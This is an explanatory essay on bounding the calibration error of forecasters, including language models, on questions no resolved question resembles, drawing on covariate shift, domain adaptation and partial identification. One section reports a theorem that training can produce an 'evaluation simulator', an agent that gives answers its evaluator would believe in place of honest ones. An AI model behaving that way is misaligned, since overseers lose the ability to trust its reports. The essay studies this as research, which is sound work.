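# Bounding calibration error on questions unlike any that have been resolved

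## Calibration, resolved questions and the problem of missing answers

Calibration is the match between a forecaster's stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a calibrated weather service gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time. Meteorologists were the first to study calibration, which they used to assess rain forecasts. It has since become a common check on medical risk models and image classifiers, and more recently on large language models, which researchers now test as forecasters of real events. Pampari and Ermon (2020) give a medical example in *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift*: if a model puts the diabetes risk for a patient profile at 70%, about 70 of 100 similar patients should have the disease.

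Checking calibration requires knowing the answers to the questions. We know within a day whether it rained, but nobody can measure calibration error on questions about events centuries away or unobservable causes. An analyst can sometimes bound the error instead, by working out the smallest and largest values it could have, given the data and a stated assumption about how the unanswered questions differ from the answered ones.

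### The calibration curve and its error

Let x be the recorded features of a yes-or-no question, such as its subject and how far in the future it resolves. A forecaster f assigns the question a probability of yes, called the forecast s = f(x). The answer Y is 1 if the question resolves yes and 0 if it resolves no. The outcome probability η(x) is the true probability that a question with features x resolves yes. Nobody can observe η(x) directly, because each question gives only one yes or no answer.

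The calibration curve gives the share of questions that resolve yes among those that receive the forecast s:

c(s) = E[Y | f(X) = s] = E[η(X) | f(X) = s]

Here E is an average, X is a question drawn at random, and the bar restricts the average to questions with that forecast. As the right-hand form shows, the curve at each forecast averages the outcome probabilities of all questions with that forecast, and those questions may be quite unlike one another.

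A forecaster is perfectly calibrated if c(s) = s for every forecast it issues. Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020), in *Distribution-free binary classification*, point out that this condition is weaker than s = η(x). A forecaster that states the true probability of every outcome is calibrated, but so is one that ignores the question and always states the overall share of yes answers.

The usual summary of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE, the average distance between the forecast and the curve:

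ECE = E|s − c(s)| = E|s − E[Y | s]|

Take an invented forecaster that only ever states one of five probabilities, each for a fifth of its questions. After the answers come in, the record looks like this:

| Forecast s | Share of questions | Observed frequency of yes, c(s) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20% | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 0.3 | 20% | 0.33 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 20% | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 0.7 | 20% | 0.66 | 0.04 |
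| 0.9 | 20% | 0.87 | 0.03 |

The ECE is (0.02 + 0.03 + 0.00 + 0.04 + 0.03) / 5 = 0.024. On average, the stated probability differs from the frequency by 2.4 percentage points, which is good.

The invented forecaster uses only five values and needs no bins, but real forecasters use many more, so analysts pool similar forecasts into bins. Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, cut the range from 0 to 1 into ten equal bins. They compare the average forecast in each bin with the observed frequency and weight each gap by the bin's share of the questions. Pooling can hide errors, because forecasts that are too high for some questions can cancel out forecasts that are too low for others in the same bin. Gupta and colleagues note that binning provably understates the ECE of forecasters with continuous output.

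### Accuracy and the Brier score

Accuracy, in the narrow sense, is the share of forecasts that fall on the right side of one half. Excluding forecasts of 0.5, the forecaster in the table has an accuracy of 77%. Replacing every 0.1 and 0.3 with 0.01, and every 0.7 and 0.9 with 0.99, leaves accuracy at 77% because no forecast crosses one half, but it raises the ECE from 0.024 to 0.176.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between forecast and answer. It contains a calibration part and a part that has nothing to do with calibration, because at any given forecast the answers scatter around c(s):

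E(s − Y)² = E(s − c(s))² + E[c(s)(1 − c(s))]

The term E(s − c(s))² is a squared calibration error. The term E[c(s)(1 − c(s))] is small when the forecaster sorts questions into groups where nearly all the answers agree. For the forecaster in the table, the two terms are about 0.001 and 0.183, which add up to a Brier score of 0.184. That is close to the scores of three language models in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which ranged from 0.161 to 0.183 on 568 resolved questions, compared with 0.084 for the human community on the forecasting platform Metaculus.

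A forecaster that answered every question with the overall frequency, 0.496, would have an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.25. Its calibration would be better than that of the forecaster in the table, but its Brier score would be worse. This is an extreme case of what Peng and colleagues warn about, that a lower ECE need not bring a lower Brier score. A low Brier score can also be misleading. If only a tenth of the questions resolve yes, a constant forecast of 0.1 scores 0.09 without any knowledge of the individual questions. For this reason, *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) compares each model with the base rate, using a sample of 3,000 questions from more than 600,000 resolved markets on the betting site Polymarket.

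All three measures depend on Y, so they apply only to *resolved questions*, those whose answers are known. The *target questions* are those on which we want to know the calibration but don't have the answers.

### Reweighting the resolved questions

An analyst who lacks answers to the target questions might use the answers to resolved questions instead, but the two sets usually contain different mixes of questions. The density p(x) is roughly how common questions at x are among the resolved ones, and q(x) is the corresponding density for the target questions. The support of either set is the region of question space where its questions occur. Overlap holds when the support of the target questions lies inside the support of the resolved ones, so that every kind of target question also appears among the resolved questions.

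The usual further assumption is called covariate shift. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (Dong, Jiang and Yang, 2026) defines it as a change in the mix of questions that leaves the probability of each answer to a given question the same. In the notation here, p and q differ but η(x) is the same for both sets.

Two sets of questions can have the same η(x) but different calibration curves, because the curve averages η(x) over the questions that share a forecast, and that average can change with the mix of questions. In an artificial example, Pampari and Ermon calibrated a classifier on one set of points. Among the points in that set to which it gave a probability of 70 to 80%, 70 to 80% were positive. On a second set with the same η(x) but a different mix of points, nearly all the points in that band were positive.

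Dong and colleagues showed that the calibration curve carries over from the resolved questions to the target questions if and only if, at each forecast, the average of η(x) is the same over both sets. In their illustration, the resolved inputs cluster around −0.5 and the target inputs around +0.5, but the forecast and the outcome probability depend only on the distance from zero, so the curve doesn't change. A large shift can thus be harmless, but checking the condition requires information about η(x) on the target questions, which is unknown.

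If overlap holds, there is a standard repair, which is to count each resolved question more or less heavily according to the ratio

w(x) = q(x) / p(x)

Pampari and Ermon derive that, under covariate shift, an average over target questions equals an average over resolved questions weighted by q(x)/p(x). The target average weights each question-answer pair by q(x) times the probability of that answer given x. Among the resolved questions, the same pair has probability p(x) times the probability of the answer given x. Multiplying and dividing by this second probability gives an average over resolved questions, weighted by the ratio of the two. Under covariate shift the answer probabilities are equal, so they cancel and leave q(x)/p(x). For the calibration curve, Gupta and colleagues apply these weights within each bin, dividing the total weight of the questions that resolved yes by the total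 weight of all the questions in the bin.

Suppose that the 0.66 in the table, at forecast 0.7, comes from 1,000 resolved questions. Of these, 800 look a month ahead and resolve yes 70% of the time, and 200 look a year ahead and resolve yes 50% of the time. Among the target questions with the same forecast the proportions are reversed, with 20% looking a month ahead and 80% a year. A month-ahead question then gets the weight 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and a year-ahead question 0.8/0.2 = 4. The weighted frequency is

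(800 × 0.25 × 0.7 + 200 × 4 × 0.5) / (800 × 0.25 + 200 × 4) = 540 / 1,000 = 0.54

The gap at this forecast grows from 0.04 to 0.16, although the forecaster has not changed and each group of questions behaves as it did before.

In practice the ratio has to be estimated. Pampari and Ermon do this by training a classifier to tell the two sets apart, which requires no answers to the target questions. With equal numbers from both sets, a question that the classifier gives an 80% chance of being a target question has an estimated weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4, as above.

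Weighting the answers makes the estimate less precise, because a minority of them now carries most of the weight. In the example, the standard error of the frequency, its typical chance error, rises from about 0.015 to 0.028. Gupta and colleagues prove a guarantee for known, bounded weights that loosens with the square of the ratio between the largest weight and the smallest, and Dong and colleagues name instability under large ratios as one of the main criticisms of the method. If the set of 1,000 had included two year-ahead questions instead of 200, each would have had a weight of 400, and the estimate would have depended almost entirely on two answers.

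Suppose 20% of the target questions look a month ahead, 50% a year and 30% a century. No century-ahead question has resolved, so p(x) = 0 there, and the ratio is 0.3/0, which is undefined. The classifier has the same problem, since it can recognise a century-ahead question with certainty and the implied odds are infinite. An analyst who applies the formula anyway gets (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5) / 0.7 ≈ 0.557. This looks like any other estimate, but it describes only the 70% of target questions that have resolved counterparts. Pampari and Ermon warn that the estimate can be undefined or simply incorrect when the supports fail to match.

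Assuming a common η(x) does not help here. *Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) makes this assumption only for x where both densities are positive, and also assumes an upper bound on their ratio. For a century-ahead question, the resolved questions provide no frequency that η(x) could equal.

### Too few answers, or answers to other questions

An estimate of calibration error can be wrong because too few questions have been resolved, or because the resolved questions differ from the ones the estimate is meant to cover. Econometricians treat these as separate problems, and more data of the same kind helps only with the first.

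When few questions have resolved, calibration estimates are prone to sampling error. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* reports a calibration curve for Anthropic's Claude that spikes to an observed frequency of 100% for forecasts between 0.5 and 0.6. Only three questions fell into that bin, and all three resolved yes. Three independent questions with a true probability of 0.55 would all resolve yes about one time in six, so the spike is little evidence of miscalibration.

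An analyst can fix this by waiting for more questions to resolve. Gupta and colleagues give a margin for the observed frequencies that holds for all bins at once, at a chosen confidence level and for any distribution of questions. For five forecast levels and 95% confidence, their formula gives a margin of at most about 0.205 with 200 answers per level, 0.046 with 2,000 and 0.013 with 20,000. The margin is much narrower when nearly all the answers are the same.

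The century-ahead questions have the other kind of problem, a failure of identification. The econometrician Charles Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, traces the formal distinction to a 1949 paper by Tjalling Koopmans. Koopmans proposed assuming complete knowledge of the distribution that generates the observations, as if one had infinitely many of them, and asking what remains unknown. Whatever remains is a problem of identification. Manski (2022) explains in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* that more data of the same kind cannot solve such a problem, and that only stronger assumptions or a new kind of data can help.

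Econometricians call a quantity point identified if unlimited data would determine it exactly. It is partially identified if unlimited data, together with the assumptions, would narrow it to a set that contains more than one value but not every logically possible value. Manski calls this set the identified set.

His standard example is missing outcomes. Someone draws a random sample from a population, and some of the people in it never report their outcome. Enlarging the sample adds people who report and people who don't in the same proportions, so it makes the estimated average outcome more precise for those who report but gives no information about the average for those who don't.

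Target questions fit this description closely. Yang, Kuchibhotla and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2022), in *Doubly Robust Calibration of Prediction Sets under Covariate Shift*, recast covariate shift as a missing-data problem by labelling each case 0 if its answer is known and 1 if it is not. Assuming a common η(x) then means assuming that answers are *missing at random*, meaning that among questions with the same features, whether an answer is missing does not depend on what the answer is. They add overlap as a separate requirement and note that the missing-at-random condition cannot be tested without further assumptions.

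Manski thinks the assumption is rarely credible outside an ideal randomized experiment, where a lottery decides which outcomes go unseen. Forecasting questions look like a bad case for it, because the ones that resolve do so by asking about the near future and about things that somebody records, and both traits may be related to how predictable the questions are. Among questions with the same recorded features, such as horizon and subject, the missing answers might still be a matter of chance. This argument has some force when every combination of features includes both resolved and unresolved questions. But once horizon is one of the features, the century-ahead questions have no resolved questions to be compared with. The next section covers formal impossibility results, which make the same point without relying on examples.

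### Questions that have no resolved counterpart

Questions that are still open are a mild case of the missing-answer problem. *ForecastBench* (2024), a benchmark that continually poses new questions to language models, scores open market questions against the previous day's crowd forecast, on the grounds that crowd forecasts move toward the truth as the resolution date approaches. Once the market resolves, the actual answer replaces the crowd forecast.

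For questions about the far future, no such replacement comes in time to be useful. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) ask how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, and experts have projected sea-level rise to the year 2300. Such questions will resolve long after the forecasters have died and any decisions based on their forecasts have been made.

We can never observe the result of an action that nobody takes. Karger and colleagues consider the pair "how many will die if the government mandates masks?" and "how many will die if it does not?" Only one of these questions will resolve, and its answer is a poor guide to the other's. A government is more likely to mandate masks when deaths are already high, so the resolved question may show many deaths with a mandate even if mandates save lives. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*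 (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) makes the same point about betting markets on health measures. Both papers propose rewarding forecasters by comparing them with other forecasters. That may well produce careful work, and in an experiment on questions that did resolve, the forecasters whom Karger and colleagues rewarded this way were as accurate as those scored on the outcomes. But the method doesn't provide an outcome Y for questions that never resolve.

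The truth of a contested claim, or the cause of an event, may never come to light. Proposals for AI systems that only predict and do not act, such as LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, rely on calibrated probabilities for such hidden facts. Risk analysts face a related difficulty when they estimate underlying rates. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) lists the safety of a reactor design that exists only as a proposal and the chance that an attacker with given skills breaks through a given defence. Even one successful attack would be compatible with a wide range of underlying success rates.

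Lorenz and Fritz could not directly check how well language models estimate such quantities, so they tested them on quantities with known answers. They gave panels of language models the success rates of various AI agents on three cybersecurity benchmarks, withheld one rate, and asked for an estimate of it. The two strongest models did well, with an ECE between 1.6 and 4.1 percentage points. On the CyberGym benchmark, the largest error was in the top bin, where the agent whose rate was withheld had outperformed every agent shown to the panel. A single bin is weak evidence by itself, but the panel had to extrapolate beyond its examples there, as it would for the quantities that prompted the study.

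### The target questions in the running example

Suppose the forecaster in the table also answers a set of target questions, with the same mix of forecasts: a fifth each at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. None of the target questions has a known answer, and no resolved question resembles them. To exclude sampling error, we treat the five observed frequencies on the resolved questions as exact, as if there were unlimited resolved questions.

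Write c_Q(s) for the calibration curve on the target questions. Their expected calibration error is

ECE_Q = (|0.1 − c_Q(0.1)| + |0.3 − c_Q(0.3)| + |0.5 − c_Q(0.5)| + |0.7 − c_Q(0.7)| + |0.9 − c_Q(0.9)|) / 5

We know the five forecasts and the weight of one-fifth on each, but not the five frequencies c_Q(0.1) to c_Q(0.9). The mix of forecasts looks the same in both sets, but that doesn't justify filling in 0.12, 0.33, 0.50, 0.66 and 0.87 from the table and reporting a calibration error of 0.024 again. The mix depends only on f and the questions, so it would be the same whether the target questions at 0.9 resolved yes nine times in ten or never.

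## Why resolved questions cannot settle calibration elsewhere

The forecaster in the running example has a calibration error of 0.024 on its resolved questions. Two opposite accounts of its target questions fit that record equally well, and a million more resolved questions would not help us choose between them.

### Two worlds with the same record

Suppose the target questions look a century ahead, and those at forecast 0.9 ask whether some existing institution will still exist then. In world A, institutions last as the forecaster expects, and nine in ten of these questions resolve yes. In world B, an upheaval destroys all the institutions within the century, and every one of these questions resolves no. At the other four forecasts, the frequency of yes equals the forecast in both worlds. The calibration error at forecast 0.9 is 0 in world A and 0.9 in world B, so ECE_Q is 0 in world A and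 0.9/5 = 0.18 in world B.

Three premises are enough to show that no analyst can tell the two worlds apart:

1. The analyst has the resolved questions with their answers, the target questions without answers, and the forecasts on both.
2. No target question has the same features as a resolved one, so p(x) = 0 wherever q(x) > 0.
3. The analyst makes no assumption that limits η(x) on the target questions.

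By the second premise, η(x) can take the same values in both worlds on every resolved question and still differ on the target questions. By the third, the analyst has no grounds for excluding either world. Now take any data set the analyst might obtain, with independently drawn questions. Its probability is

∏ p(xᵢ) η(xᵢ)^yᵢ (1 − η(xᵢ))^(1 − yᵢ) × ∏ q(xⱼ)

The first product runs over the resolved questions and the second over the target questions. The outcome probability appears only in the first product, where the worlds agree, so every possible data set is equally probable in worlds A and B. An estimator computes a number from the data, so its results have the same distribution in both worlds.

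The data are equally probable in the two worlds, but ECE_Q is 0 in one and 0.18 in the other. Any single estimate is therefore off by at least 0.09 in at least one of them, so in at least one world the estimator misses by 0.09 or more at least half the time, however many questions have resolved. A confidence interval that contains the true error at least 95% of the time in each world must contain both 0 and 0.18 at least 90% of the time. Bayesian updating also leaves the analyst's prior odds between the two worlds unchanged, because the data are equally probable in both.

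The data also cannot distinguish world A from a milder world than B, in which seven in ten of the questions at 0.9 resolve yes and the calibration error is 0.04. The analyst can exclude such worlds only by assuming something about the target questions. The next section calculates how far apart the worlds can be when the analyst assumes nothing.

### A common link between question and answer

Assuming covariate shift, meaning that resolved and target questions share a common η(x), does not distinguish the two worlds, because the assumption holds in both. World A has one η(x) for all questions, and world B has another. The assumption only constrains the outcome probabilities of questions that belong to both sets, and here there are none. In *On the inductive biases of deep domain adaptation*, Siry, Hémadou and colleagues (2021) call the constraint "nonbinding" in such cases. They are discussing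 image recognition, where a classifier might learn digits from photographs of house numbers and then have to read handwritten ones, with no image in both collections.

An analyst can make covariate shift a substantive assumption by describing questions coarsely, say by subject alone. Month-ahead and century-ahead questions about politics then have the same features, and overlap holds. But η(x) for "politics" now averages over horizons, and there is little reason to expect the same average in both sets. If the analyst instead describes each question by its full wording, hardly any wording occurs twice, so covariate shift becomes almost impossible to violate and therefore useless. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) note in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that when the space of possible cases is much larger than the samples, the same case is unlikely to appear in both samples,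 so any pattern of answers is consistent with covariate shift.

### The impossibility theorems for domain adaptation

Domain adaptation is the machine-learning name for training a predictor on cases from one source for use on cases from another. In the setting of Ben-David and colleagues, a learning method receives any number of answered cases from the source and any number of unanswered cases from the target. It returns a classifier that answers yes or no. Its benchmark is the best classifier in some class chosen beforehand, such as all rules of the form "yes below a threshold, no above it". Researchers commonly rely on three assumptions:

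- Covariate shift holds.
- The two sets of cases lie close together. The measure of distance compares how much of each set falls in any region where two classifiers of the class disagree.
- Some single classifier in the class has a low error on both sets.

Ben-David and colleagues prove that covariate shift plus either one of the other two assumptions is not enough. For any tolerance, there are source and target distributions such that, whatever the learning method and however large the samples, some set of correct answers to the target cases satisfies the two assumptions to within that tolerance but defeats the method. With a probability of at least one half, the method's classifier is then wrong on at least half the target cases, which is no better than tossing a coin. The theorems place only weak conditions on the class of classifiers. One theorem, for example, requires the class to be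 simple relative to the number of possible cases, and any class of finite VC dimension (a standard measure of how flexibly a class can label cases) qualifies if that number is unlimited.

The proof constructs two possible worlds. In both, the source cases sit at the odd multiples of a tiny step along a line and all have the answer no, while the target cases sit at the even multiples. The distance between the two sets is therefore tiny, but they have no point in common. The target answers are all yes in one world and all no in the other, and covariate shift holds in both. Any classifier is right about each target case in exactly one world, so its two error rates add up to 1, and at least one is 0.5 or more. The learning method has no information about which world is the true one.

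These theorems are about producing a good classifier, whereas the problem here is to measure an existing forecaster. If a forecaster only ever states 0 or 1, its gap at forecast 1 is the share of those questions that resolve no, and its gap at forecast 0 is the share that resolve yes. Its ECE is therefore its classification error, the share of all questions it gets wrong. If that share is 0.1 on the target cases under one labelling, it is 0.9 under the other, so the construction rules out measurement as well.

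Ben-David and colleagues also report that if the two sets are close together and some single classifier does well on both, even the simplest learning method succeeds, and the covariate shift assumption becomes redundant. An analyst can estimate how close the sets are using only the questions. The joint error of the best single classifier is harder to estimate because it depends on the target answers. Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory*, call it the "nonestimable term" in bounds of this kind and note that quantifying it usually takes at least some answers from the target.

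Reweighting can fail badly in this setting. In two examples, Ben-David and colleagues spread the source cases evenly between 0 and 1 and confine the target cases to a short stretch at the upper end. The source answers are all yes, except for a run of no answers just below the target stretch and twice as long. An unweighted threshold rule makes the fewest source errors by switching from yes to no where that run begins, so it answers no on every target case. A reweighted rule counts only the source cases in the target stretch, so it answers yes on every target case. If the target answers are yes, the reweighted rule is always right and the unweighted rule is always wrong. If the target answers are no, the results are reversed. This second example violates covariate shift, but they restore it by interleaving the source and target cases in the upper stretch.

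A little overlap between source and target helps little more than none. According to the same paper, the examples still hold if the source gives every missing case some very small weight. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David and Urner, 2012) shows that even under very strong assumptions about how source and target relate, the total sample size a learner needs grows without limit as the space of possible cases grows, and the space of possible forecasting questions is very large.

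### Overlap between forecasts

The target questions receive the same five forecasts as the resolved ones, so an analyst might ignore the questions' features and use the forecast as x. Overlap then holds, every weight is 1, and the estimate is 0.024 again.

This assumes that c_Q(s) = c(s), which is the point in doubt. At forecast 0.9, the frequency on the resolved questions is 0.87 in both worlds, but on the target questions it is 0.90 in world A and 0 in world B. The assumption is therefore slightly false in world A and badly false in world B.

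The equation can fail even when the questions overlap, as the example of month-ahead and year-ahead questions showed. Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, extend the point from forecasts to any function of the features. They conclude that covariate shift over the features carries over to the function's values for every pair of distributions only if the function is invertible, meaning that it gives different cases different values. A forecaster that assigns only five values to thousands of questions is far from invertible.

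An analyst can test versions of the assumption that the curve carries over by dividing the resolved questions by subject or horizon, estimating the curve on some of the groups, and checking it on the others. If the curve holds up across twenty groups, that is good evidence about a twenty-first group chosen in the same way. But the target questions are chosen differently, because they are unresolved, and the forecaster would pass the same tests in world B.

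By this standard, even trusting tomorrow's weather forecast requires an assumption, because no forecast for tomorrow's date has ever resolved. Meteorologists assume that the date makes no difference beyond season and climate, and without that assumption the two-world argument applies to their forecasts too. Each new day tests the assumption, and it has held up a great many times, but nobody has checked whether a forecaster's record on month-ahead questions holds a century ahead.

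### Shared representations

A single forecast leaves out nearly everything about a question, so a richer summary might do better. Researchers in domain adaptation train neural networks to turn each case into a list of numbers, called a representation, that makes source and target cases look alike while keeping the source answers predictable. For forecasting questions, the summary might include how many separate events a yes requires and how often similar events have happened before. Month-ahead and century-ahead questions could then have the same values.

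Mapping questions to a new representation leaves a problem whether or not the map is invertible. An invertible map gives different questions different representations, so if the resolved and target questions did not overlap before, they do not overlap afterwards. A map that creates overlap must give some resolved and some target questions the same representation, which discards whatever distinguished them. If the discarded information affects the answer, the frequencies among the resolved questions with that representation are wrong for the target questions.

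Johansson and colleagues bound the target error by the sum of a reweighted source error, a term for the lack of overlap between the representations, and a term for information lost in the map. The analyst can estimate the first two terms from data but not the third. An invertible map makes the third term zero but does not shrink the second.

A representation that makes source and target cases look alike can still lead to wrong predictions on every target case. Suppose the cases are points in a square, and the answer is yes in the upper half and no in the lower half. All the source cases lie in the upper-left and lower-right quarters, and all the target cases lie in the other two. A representation that keeps only height, or only horizontal position, makes the source and target cases look exactly alike. Either one also allows perfect prediction of the source answers, because every source point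 on the left is a yes and every one on the right is a no. On the target cases, the rule based on height is always right and the rule based on horizontal position is always wrong. Nothing in the source answers or the unlabelled target cases favours height. Zhao and colleagues (2019) construct a similar counterexample in *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation*.

Forcing the representations to match can reduce accuracy even where the original cases already overlap. Siry and colleagues trained a classifier on handwritten digits in equal proportions and tested it on the same kind of digits in unequal ones. Plain training reached 99% accuracy. Training that forced the two sets of representations to match reached only 67%, because the method had to place some digits among others of a different class to even out the proportions.

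Even so, these methods often work. In a standard test, classifiers learn from plain handwritten digits and must then read digits laid over colour photographs. The two sets of images have essentially no overlap. Johansson and colleagues report earlier results of over 55% accuracy from the plain digits alone, over 80% when the learner also sees target images without their answers, and over 95% with target answers. They take this as support for the existence of a shared representation in that case. The researchers could measure this accuracy because they had the target answers. Siry and colleagues also point to selective reporting. Papers often include the transfer from house numbers to handwritten digits but never the reverse, where their own matched classifier reached 15% and chance is 10%.

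Siry and colleagues attribute the successes largely to assumptions built into the training, such as starting from a network that has already learned to recognise objects. To show that starting this way can also hurt, they greyed out one of ten pixels in each photograph and made its position the correct answer. The position always matched the type of object in the source images but was unrelated to it in the target images. A classifier could therefore be perfect on the source either by recognising the object or by finding the pixel. The network that had already learned to recognise objects did worse on the target than one trained from scratch, though it did better on most of the ordinary transfers.

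### Models with a fixed form

A parametric model avoids the two-world argument by dropping the third premise. If η(x) belongs to a known family of functions with a few unknown parameters, the resolved questions may determine those parameters, which then determine η(x) everywhere.

Dong, Liu and Mao (2025), in *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, describe a case where the source answers determine all the target answers. The cases lie on a circle, and a straight line through the centre separates the yes answers from the no answers. The source cases fill one quarter of the circle, and the target cases fill the quarter directly opposite. Each target case is then diametrically opposite a source case, and any line through the centre separates the two, so they have opposite answers. If the target cases fill a neighbouring quarter instead, the source answers may leave the position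 of the line open, and then even the best learner gets a quarter of the target cases wrong on average. The opposite quarter is farther away than the neighbouring one, so the transfer is possible because of the form of the rule, not the distance. With a curved boundary, the opposite quarter would be as uncertain as any other.

That paper also addresses the objection that the theorems of Ben-David and colleagues concern the worst case and so might depend on rare situations. Dong, Liu and Mao instead average over a prior distribution of possible situations. With unlimited data, their learner knows the rule on the source cases but can infer the rule elsewhere only through the prior. They prove that the remaining uncertainty about the target answers sets a lower bound on any learner's error. Averaging therefore helps only to the extent that the prior already links the source and target cases.

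The forecasting example shows how much depends on the choice of family. Among questions forecast at 0.7, 70% of the month-ahead ones and 50% of the year-ahead ones resolved yes. Three models express the log-odds of yes, ln(η/(1 − η)), as a linear function of some transformation of the horizon h, measured in years. Each has two parameters and fits both frequencies exactly.

| Log-odds of yes are linear in | Month ahead | Year ahead | Century ahead | Gap from forecast 0.7 |
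|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/h | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| log h | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.53 |
| h | 0.70 | 0.50 | below 0.001 | 0.70 |

If the first model is correct, nearly all the decline in frequency happens within the first year, whereas if the third is correct, almost no century-ahead question given this forecast resolves yes. Resolving questions at other horizons, such as three months or five years, might well rule out one or two of these models. But other models would fit the new answers and still disagree about a century, since a function can match the answers up to the longest resolved horizon and then change direction.

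The usual confidence interval for each model's century-ahead frequency also greatly understates the uncertainty. It accounts for sampling error but takes the model's form as correct, so with enough resolved questions it shrinks to a point. A weaker assumption, such as a limit on how fast η(x) can change between similar questions, would leave a range of values instead of a single number.

### Answers that an evaluator can check

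A recent theorem about AI systems comes close to this argument. Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of training an AI system to report honestly what it believes, including about things its developers cannot observe. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, model an evaluator that rewards an answer when it matches the evaluator's own best guess. They assume the following:

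- The evaluator never makes a mistake in the situations used for training, but does make mistakes in some other situation.
- The training method is indifferent between all agents that perform optimally in training. For all the developers know, it may produce any of them.

They prove that the method may then produce an "evaluation simulator", an agent that gives the answer the evaluator would believe instead of an honest one. In one of their examples, an agent learns to judge whether code is correct from a human engineer's labels, which are always right. Predicting whether the code is correct and predicting what the engineer would conclude earn the same reward on every training example. The two predictions differ on code with flaws too subtle for the engineer to notice.

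In the proof, two goals lead to the same optimal behaviour in every training situation but to different behaviour elsewhere, so more training of the same kind cannot distinguish between them. The indifference assumption plays the same role as the third premise of the two-world argument. It is a strong assumption, because real training methods favour some solutions over others, and developers who knew that theirs favoured honest agents could reject it. But to know that, they would need information about behaviour in situations where nobody can check the answers. The proof also shows only that a simulator may result, not how likely that is.

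The theorem does not directly cover calibration, because its agents name a single value instead of stating a probability. An honest agent names the value it considers most likely, so it gives the same answer whether it is 51% or 99% sure. One can easily imagine a version for probabilities, in which one forecaster states the probability that an event happens and another states the probability that the official record will show it as having happened. If the record is right on every resolved question, the two could make identical forecasts on those questions and have the same calibration error, but they would differ on events that the record gets wrong. Friedl and colleagues prove nothing about this case, though they say their results apply to systems that only predict, such as the proposed Scientist AI.

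An honest forecaster can still have badly calibrated beliefs. Friedl and colleagues show that an agent's honest answers are true when the agent is capable enough and its observations determine the answer with certainty. Questions about the next century don't meet the second condition, because nothing anyone can observe today determines whether a given institution will survive.

The two results also differ in what might overcome them. The theorem concerns training that depends only on an agent's behaviour, and its authors suggest that methods for examining a system's internal workings could provide better feedback. Such methods might well distinguish an honest agent from a simulator, but they could not distinguish world A from world B, because the forecaster's behaviour and internal workings are the same in both worlds, which differ only in what happens to the institutions.

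## Bounds that assume nothing, or only a limit on the gap

The forecaster's calibration error on the target questions is 0 in World A and 0.18 in World B, and the resolved questions are consistent with both. They are also consistent with other worlds, some with much larger errors than B. An analyst can bound the error without assuming anything about the missing answers by finding which answers to the unanswered questions would make it as large as possible and which would make it as small as possible.

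### Replacing missing answers with their extremes

The method comes from econometrics. Manski (1988), in *Anatomy of the Selection Problem*, considered random samples in which the researcher never learns some people's outcomes. Let Z be 1 if the researcher observes the outcome Y and 0 if not. The average outcome is a mixture of two groups:

E[Y] = E[Y | Z = 1] P(Z = 1) + E[Y | Z = 0] P(Z = 0)

A large sample reveals every term on the right except E[Y | Z = 0], the average among people whose outcomes are missing. If Y is a yes-or-no outcome, this average lies between 0 and 1. Inserting 0 and then 1 gives

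P(Y = 1 | Z = 1) P(Z = 1) ≤ P(Y = 1) ≤ P(Y = 1 | Z = 1) P(Z = 1) + P(Z = 0)

The width of the range is P(Z = 0), the share of outcomes that are missing. It doesn't depend on what the observed outcomes were.

Manski's example is a survey of homeless people in Minneapolis. Interviewers spoke to 106 men in December 1985 and looked for them again six months later. They found 64, of whom 21 had a home. If none of the 42 missing men had a home, the share of men with a home is 21/106, or 0.20. If all of them did, it is 63/106, or 0.59. The interviewers found 14 of 31 women, and 3 of these had a home, so the women's range is 0.10 to 0.65. An analyst who dropped the missing people would report 0.33 for men and 0.21 for women, and might conclude that men leave homelessness more often. The bounds don't support that conclusion, because the men's range lies entirely inside the women's.

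These bounds are sharp because every value between them corresponds to some possible set of missing outcomes. No narrower range is valid without more data or an assumption. *Partial identification using random set theory* (2011) defines the sharp region in the same way, as the set of all values that are observationally equivalent given the data and the maintained assumptions.

The method needs outcomes with known limits. It can't bound average income, because a few missing people might be arbitrarily rich. But the share of people with an income below a given amount always lies between 0 and 1, as does the share of questions that resolve yes. Statisticians considered worst cases for missing survey answers in the 1950s, but according to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), William Cochran gave up the idea because the results were often very conservative. In *Identification Problems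 in the Social Sciences*, Manski (1992) blames the long neglect of bounds partly on social scientists' fixation on exact estimates, which led them to assume bounds were uninformative.

That pessimism is justified for some questions. *Nonparametric Bounds on Treatment Effects* (Manski, 1989) studies cases where each person receives one treatment and the outcome under the other is missing. Pairs of conditional forecasting questions have the same structure. Suppose half of all governments mandate masks, and deaths exceed some threshold in 30% of the countries with a mandate and 20% of those without. If every country had a mandate, the share above the threshold would be between 0.15 and 0.65. If none did, it would be between 0.10 and 0.60. The effect of a mandate is therefore between −0.45 and 0.55. For yes-or-no outcomes, this range always has a width of 1 and contains zero, so whether the treatment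 helps or harms can't be determined from the data alone.

### The calibration error when no target question has an answer

For the target questions in the running example, every answer is missing. The frequency c_Q(s) at each forecast could be anything from 0 to 1. Its distance from s is smallest when c_Q(s) = s, and largest when c_Q(s) is at whichever end of the scale is farther from s. That largest distance is s or 1 − s, whichever is greater. Since nothing links the frequency at one forecast to the frequency at another, the analyst can choose the worst case separately for each and average them:

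0 ≤ ECE_Q ≤ E[max(s, 1 − s)]

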